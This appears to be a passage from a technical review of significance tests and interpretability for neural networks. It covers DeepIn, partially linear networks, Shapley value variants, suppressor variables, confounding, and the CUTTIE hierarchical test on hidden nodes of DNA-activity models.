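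Tan and colleagues define a normalised matrix whose rows have length one and whose first non-zero entry in each row is positive. Its singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, are positive and decreasing. They derive a normal distribution for this matrix and then show that, if the column is zero, the test statistic from any fitted version agrees with the one from the normalised matrix.

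However, the normalisation does not always determine a unique matrix. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) meets all these conditions, as does one with rows (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and adjusting $g$ can give the same function with either. The result for individual entries therefore seems to need another condition. The column test is less vulnerable to this problem, because recombining the rows leaves a zero column at zero.

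For the test, Tan and colleagues train another network to predict the covariates from $BX$, then combine its output with the slopes of $g$ to estimate a covariance matrix. The statistic for a covariate has one component for each remaining combination. The test compares the sum of the squared components with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are components. It is similar to the joint Wald test for ordinary networks, and neither test gives the direction or size of an effect.

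In four simulated settings, the 5% test detected relevant covariates almost every time and had a false-positive rate near 5% for most irrelevant ones. A separate test of whether the network needs a given combination was slightly conservative, rejecting a true null hypothesis in 3.1% of 1,000 repetitions. The correlation parameter in these simulations never exceeded 0.2.

The error rates for single covariates are harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues tested only covariates that the penalties had kept. In the setting with 200 covariates, the penalties kept between 1% and 9% of the irrelevant ones, presumably those that looked most relevant by chance. In their theory, Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that selection is perfect in large enough samples, but then no irrelevant covariate is left to test. They also recomputed the statistics "by bootstrap". If this means resampling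 one dataset, the rates do not measure how often the test would err on new data.

Their analysis of Alzheimer's disease is much further from the theory's conditions. They predicted a cognitive test score from 192 genes in 295 people, and DeepIn kept about 138 combinations of 139 genes. $B$ therefore has about 19,000 entries, or 65 per person, whereas the theory requires this ratio to approach zero. The p-values are therefore weak evidence about the genes, although 50 of the 64 genes they tested were significant at the 5% level.

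### What the restrictions cost

How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on the data and on how the model is trained. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo predicted late arrivals for 28,573 flights from Newark airport, using departure delay, time in the air, temperature and humidity. They compared neuralGAM with an unrestricted network and with deepregression, an additive model that uses splines. The table also includes DeepIn's results, for which relative error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared outcomes.

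| Task and measure | Restricted model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Flight delays, area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | neuralGAM 0.819; deepregression 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Cognitive score, relative error (lower is better) | DeepIn 0.416 | 0.431 |
| Comments on blog posts, relative error (lower is better) | DeepIn 0.363 | 0.424 |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy (higher is better) | DeepIn 97.3% | 95.8% |

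Deepregression matched the ordinary network on the flight data although it is additive too. The lower figure for neuralGAM is therefore probably due to its training or settings, not to missing interactions. (The article's text gives slightly different figures, 0.817 for neuralGAM and 0.830 for the ordinary network.)

DeepIn's advertised error reduction of up to 30% is relative to other networks that select covariates. Compared with an ordinary network, it reduced error by about 3% for the cognitive score, well within the variation between repetitions, and by 14% for blog comments. The simpler structure helped on the blog data, where DeepIn used only 11 combinations of about 31 of the 280 covariates.

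Additive models can predict clearly worse when covariates interact. On data about wine quality, obesity and air quality, Fang and colleagues found that both kinds of explainable boosting machine predicted better than a linear model but worse than random forests and ordinary boosting, and they attribute the gap between the explainable machines and the better models to interactions. On the insurance data, McInerney and Burke's small network predicted better than an additive model, and in the network, the effect of smoking depended on BMI.

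In the earlier example with the function $X_1X_2$, the best additive model has two flat curves, like the partial dependence plots. An analyst can look for missed interactions like this one by comparing the additive model's accuracy with that of an unrestricted network.

A partially linear network allows interactions among the covariates in $W$, but not between $W$ and the covariates of interest. In the earlier example, smoking raised charges more at a high BMI. With BMI group in $W$, such a network would give the linear model's figure of $17,900 instead of the average effect of $25,000.

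The analyst also has to choose the covariates of interest before seeing the results. In the study of cognitive impairment, the eleven covariates inside the network had no coefficients or p-values. Moving them into the linear part one at a time would give eleven more models, each with different assumptions about which effects are linear. Reporting only the models with significant coefficients would bring back the selection problem that arises when an analyst chooses and tests a network on the same data.

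## What a test result does and does not explain about a network

A significant result doesn't show why a network made a particular prediction for one person, or what would happen if that person's circumstances changed. Linear regression can't show what would happen after such a change either, but its coefficients account for every individual prediction.

### The case for inference

Many popular methods explain one prediction at a time. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's predictions near a single record. Horel and Giesecke object that such local methods don't show how a network behaves overall. Mandel and Barnett agree, and add that a covariate's rank is meaningful only relative to the other covariates in the network, while a test measures each covariate against a fixed standard.

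A ranking of ten covariates puts one of them first even if all ten are pure noise. If each covariate instead gets a valid test with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, the chance that any of them is significant is at most 5%. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) makes the broader point that interpretation methods always produce an interpretation, whether or not it reflects real structure in the data.

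*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared, under standard analyses, to respond to social situations. According to the paper, several methods for explaining networks also produce plausible results for networks with random weights. It recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, with a measure of uncertainty, and testing them against alternative hypotheses.

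Like a regression table, the Wald tests and effect plots of McInerney and Burke are meant to show whether a covariate is related to the outcome, and how.

### How McInerney and Burke narrowed their claim

McInerney and Burke claimed more for this approach in 2023 than in September 2026.

| | 2023 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Improving interpretability through uncertainty quantification" | "Investigating" inference and covariate effects in shallow networks |
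| Classical theory | "Still relevant" to feedforward networks | May be useful for "suitably parsimonious" shallow networks |
| Legal duties to explain | A reason to make networks explainable | Not mentioned |
| LIME and Shapley values | Unstable, so hard to trust | "Valuable", but not the paper's focus |
| Several hidden layers | A possible extension | Not proposed; the focus is on one hidden layer |

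The main simulation results are the same in both versions, and both report the setting in which the joint test gave false positives in 49% of samples. The later version puts more emphasis on when the tests work. Both claim that tests and effect plots help make a network intelligible enough to provide relevant explanations.

The legal argument was the weakest part of the earlier case. In the 2023 version, McInerney and Burke gave the example of an insurer forecasting a person's medical expenses, and wrote that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an explanation. But the joint p-value for age is the same for every customer, so it doesn't explain an individual forecast. Mandel and Barnett's argument has a similar gap. They cite laws on a "right to explanation", which they describe as a right to information about individual decisions, but they recommend their test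 because it doesn't focus on individuals.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that an explanation of a model's decision is useful only if it makes claims that could be false, and people can contest those claims and get the decision changed if they are. A customer could contest the statement that their premium is high because the insurer's records list them as a smoker, but a p-value for smoking gives them nothing comparable to dispute.

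### What kind of explanation a test provides

Lipton also argued that "interpretability" has several meanings, and that anyone who claims it should say which one they mean. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation. The insurance network needs only 18 multiplications and two S-shaped curves, so it is easier to work through than a linear regression with hundreds of covariates. A model is decomposable if each part has its own meaning, as a regression coefficient usually does and a network weight does not. A model is algorithmically transparent if analysts understand its training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it reaches a single best solution. Linear regression has this property, but networks don't.

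Significance tests don't change any of these properties. Lipton counts trying to find out which parameters matter as a form of transparency, but a joint test or an effect plot describes how the output depends on an input, not how the network calculates the output. Both are therefore closer to what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works.

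Lipton asks that post-hoc methods have a clear objective and evidence that they achieve it. Tests do well by this standard, because the null hypothesis states the objective and simulated error rates provide the evidence. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that many other explanation methods use the fitted function to calculate a number with no established interpretation. A p-value has one, but people often get it wrong, for example by reading a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. In the insurance network with four hidden nodes, that mistake would lead someone to conclude that age has no effect on charges.

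### The network's behaviour and the world's

A network can rely on a covariate that has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose it predicts a patient's body weight from the weight of the patient's clothes and a scale reading taken with the clothes on. The best prediction is the reading minus the weight of the clothes, so including the weight of the clothes improves the prediction even if it is unrelated to body weight. If it has a standard deviation of 1 kg, leaving it out adds a typical error of about 1 kg. With enough records, a good test will therefore find the weight of the clothes significant.

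Statisticians call such a covariate a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested various explanation methods on simulated data with suppressors and found that they did not identify the suppressors as unimportant. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for popular methods in a problem with two covariates and showed that most of these methods give the suppressor some importance.

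These results correctly describe the model but are easy to misuse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that experts can't check a model just by asking whether its important covariates make sense. An expert might reject the weight model because it uses clothes, even though the model should use them. Advice based on the model could also be wrong, since changing clothes doesn't change body weight. Linear regression has the same limit and would give clothes a coefficient of −1.

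*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a related choice in calculating Shapley values. Suppose a model's prediction equals $X_1$ and does not depend on $X_2$, both covariates have a mean of zero, and their correlation is 0.8. For a person with $X_1=X_2=1$, the prediction is 1.

- The interventional version breaks the link between the covariates, so it gives $X_1$ the whole credit of 1 and $X_2$ nothing.
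- The observational version keeps the link. If the covariates are normal with equal variances, learning $X_2$ first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, and learning it after $X_1$ adds nothing. The average is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for $X_1$.

In data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues found that the observational version assigned credit to BMI in a mortality model that did not include BMI.

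Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. Applicants who have been refused a loan want to know about the lender's model. In an experiment with loan data, replacing applicants' covariates with averages in the order given by interventional values reduced the predicted risk of default much more than using the observational order. Researchers looking for genes that affect a drug response care about biology rather than a particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response to 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few covariates from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. But interventional values from a different linear model, which spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well and took seconds instead of hours.

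Researchers still disagree about when to use interventional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend them for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues object that, in risk management, these values depend on predictions for unrealistic records.

Regression coefficients, average slopes and partial covariate effects measure the effect of changing one covariate while keeping the others fixed, so they are closer to the interventional approach. Tests based on lost accuracy account for correlations between covariates but don't divide credit among correlated ones, so a gene search would need to test correlated genes as a group.

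A fitted network may also differ from the regression function in ways that are hard to detect. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) notes that frequentist error estimates are valid only if the model is correct for some parameters close to the fitted ones. Linear regression depends on its model too, but two analysts who fit it to the same data get the same coefficients, whereas two networks that fit nearly as well as the best one can use the covariates differently.

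### Detectable effects and large effects

In the linear insurance model, men's charges are an estimated $131 lower than women's, with a standard error of $333. If that were the true gap, a 5% test would have about a 50% chance of detecting it with 33,000 records and about a 97% chance with 133,000. The gap would still be only about 0.5% of the effect of smoking. Large samples can also make small effects significant in networks, as in Horel and Giesecke's house-price data, where 64 of 68 covariates were significant.

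Linear regression has this limit too, but a regression table shows the size of each effect next to its p-value. For a network, a joint test gives the p-value, and an effect plot is needed to show the size of the effect.

The size of a covariate's effect can also have more than one meaning in a network. Horel and Giesecke suggest ranking the significant covariates by their average squared slope. In their simulation, $X_1$ came first, with a statistic of 1.31, about four times that of $X_2$. But leaving out $X_1$ raised the squared error by only 0.089, compared with 0.112 for $X_2$, so by that measure $X_1$ ranked fifth. Both rankings are correct. They differ because the effect of $X_1$, $X_1^2$, is steep at both ends of its range but produces less variance than the product $X_2X_3$. In a linear model with independent covariates on the same scale, the two measures always give the same ranking,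 because both are proportional to the squared coefficient.

### Average effects and one person's prediction

A linear model's coefficients explain each prediction exactly. Covariate $j$ contributes $\beta_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ to the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction, and the contributions of all the covariates add up to that difference. For example, being ten years older than average adds $2,570 to anyone's predicted charges.

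An average effect in a network may not match the effect for any individual. Suppose a drug adds $30,000 to predicted charges for one person in a hundred, who has a rare gene variant, and nothing for everyone else. The partial covariate effect is $300, which is the correct average but not the effect for anyone. The drug may be the main reason for a high prediction for someone who takes it and has the variant, but it doesn't contribute to anyone else's prediction. The same limit applies to any model with interactions or curved effects.

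An analyst can instead compare the network's predictions for one person with and without the drug. The delta method gives an interval for the difference in a small network, and ensemble subsampling can give one in a deep network. This comparison comes much closer to explaining an individual decision. But the interval is for the difference in average outcomes between people with those covariates who take the drug and those who don't, so it doesn't show what the drug did to this person.

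Interactions also mean that a prediction may not divide into separate contributions from each covariate. If the network computes $X_1X_2$ and both covariates equal 1, the prediction is 1. Setting either covariate to zero reduces the prediction to 0, so the two contributions appear to add up to 2. Shapley values give each covariate half, but they do so by a rule for sharing credit, and a confidence interval wouldn't show that the rule was right.

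### Association and cause

Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative, depending on which other covariates a model includes. The invented figures below show how this can happen in a population with equal numbers of older and younger people.

| Group | Share vaccinated | Flu risk without vaccine | Flu risk with vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 20% | 10% |
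| Younger | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Everyone | 50% | 7.2% | 8.4% |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups, but vaccinated people have a higher risk overall because most of them are older. A network fitted without age would give an effect of +1.2 percentage points for vaccination, while one fitted with age would give a partial covariate effect of −6 points. With enough records, both effects would be highly significant, and neither result would be a statistical error.

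Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The association was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. A significance test would have confirmed the association but would not have shown that using the model this way was dangerous.

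Linear regression has the same limit. A network can adjust more flexibly for measured covariates, which may remove some bias, but it can't adjust for unmeasured ones. A partial dependence calculation for "everyone smoking" shows how the average prediction changes when every record is edited to list the person as a smoker, which may differ from the effect of everyone actually smoking. Lipton suggests using such associations as hypotheses for experiments.

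### Tests on hidden nodes

The tests described so far treat the network as a function from inputs to an output. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing*, from October 2026, applies tests to the hidden nodes. It studies networks that predict from a DNA sequence how active that stretch of DNA is in different cell types. The concepts of interest are motifs, short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise. The method, called CUTTIE, works on one layer at a time:

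1. Train the network and keep its weights fixed.
2. Score every hidden node for each input. An activation score measures how strongly the node responds, and a relevance score measures how much it contributes to the prediction for each cell type.
3. Using separate records, arrange the nodes in a tree that groups those with correlated scores. The tree runs from the whole layer down to single nodes.
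4. Using further records, test the whole layer. Move down to the two branches of a cluster only if its test is significant.

For activation scores, the null hypothesis is that a cluster of nodes carries no information about differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provides. Shah and Peters's test evaluates this by correlating the residuals of two regressions. Testing clusters rather than single nodes helps because two nearly duplicate nodes may carry a lot of information together, even though each adds little once the other is included.

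A cluster with $|C|$ of the layer's $M$ nodes is significant if

$$
p_C\le\alpha\,\frac{|C|}{M}.
$$

With 32 nodes and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is 5% for the whole layer, 1.25% for a cluster of eight and about 0.16% for a single node. These thresholds limit the chance of any false positive in the tree to 5%. To make a false positive, the procedure must first reject a true null hypothesis that has no true null above it. The clusters with such hypotheses don't overlap, so their thresholds add up to at most 5%.

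The guarantee holds only if the tree doesn't depend on the test records and each cluster's p-value is valid. Because of Shah and Peters's impossibility theorem, valid p-values require a further assumption, here that the regressions are accurate enough.

The simulations used a network with 32 hidden nodes, each built to detect one motif. Half of the motifs affected the outcome, and the network used half of the nodes, but only eight nodes met both conditions. In each setting, close to 5% of the 200 repetitions produced at least one false positive. With activation scores, the method found nodes whose motifs affected the outcome, whether or not the network used them. With relevance scores, it found only those that the network also used. Power approached 100% with 2,000 or more records. Choosing the nodes with the largest scores instead led to at least one wrong choice almost every time.

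With relevance scores and at least 2,000 records, the method selected four nodes whose motifs had no effect on the outcome but often appeared alongside motifs that did. By the study's definition these were not false positives, because the nodes carried information that the other relevance scores lacked. A node can therefore be significant even if its motif doesn't affect the outcome. The network was built by hand, and the outcomes were sums of motif effects, which suits the linear regressions in the test. Error rates could be higher in a trained network with more complicated relationships between nodes.

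CUTTIE was mainly applied to a trained network for 12 cell types in zebrafish embryos, where it selected 112 of the network's 352 nodes across five layers. If the p-values are valid, the chance of any false positive is at most 2.5%. First-layer nodes mostly related to a single cell type, while related types often shared nodes in the next three layers. Several first-layer nodes matched motifs of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cells. The evaluation used the 1,500 DNA windows most specific to each cell type, so the results may not apply to DNA in general.

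The error rate covers the selection of nodes but not the motif names the researchers gave them afterwards. They chose these names by mapping which parts of the DNA each node responded to and comparing the patterns with a database. The tests are therefore evidence that a node carries useful information, but the evidence for what it represents is descriptive.

A significant result also does not show that the network learned its information about the outcome during training. Even nodes with random weights respond to some DNA patterns, so their activations could carry information about the outcome. Running the same tests on an untrained network would provide one comparison of the kind that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.
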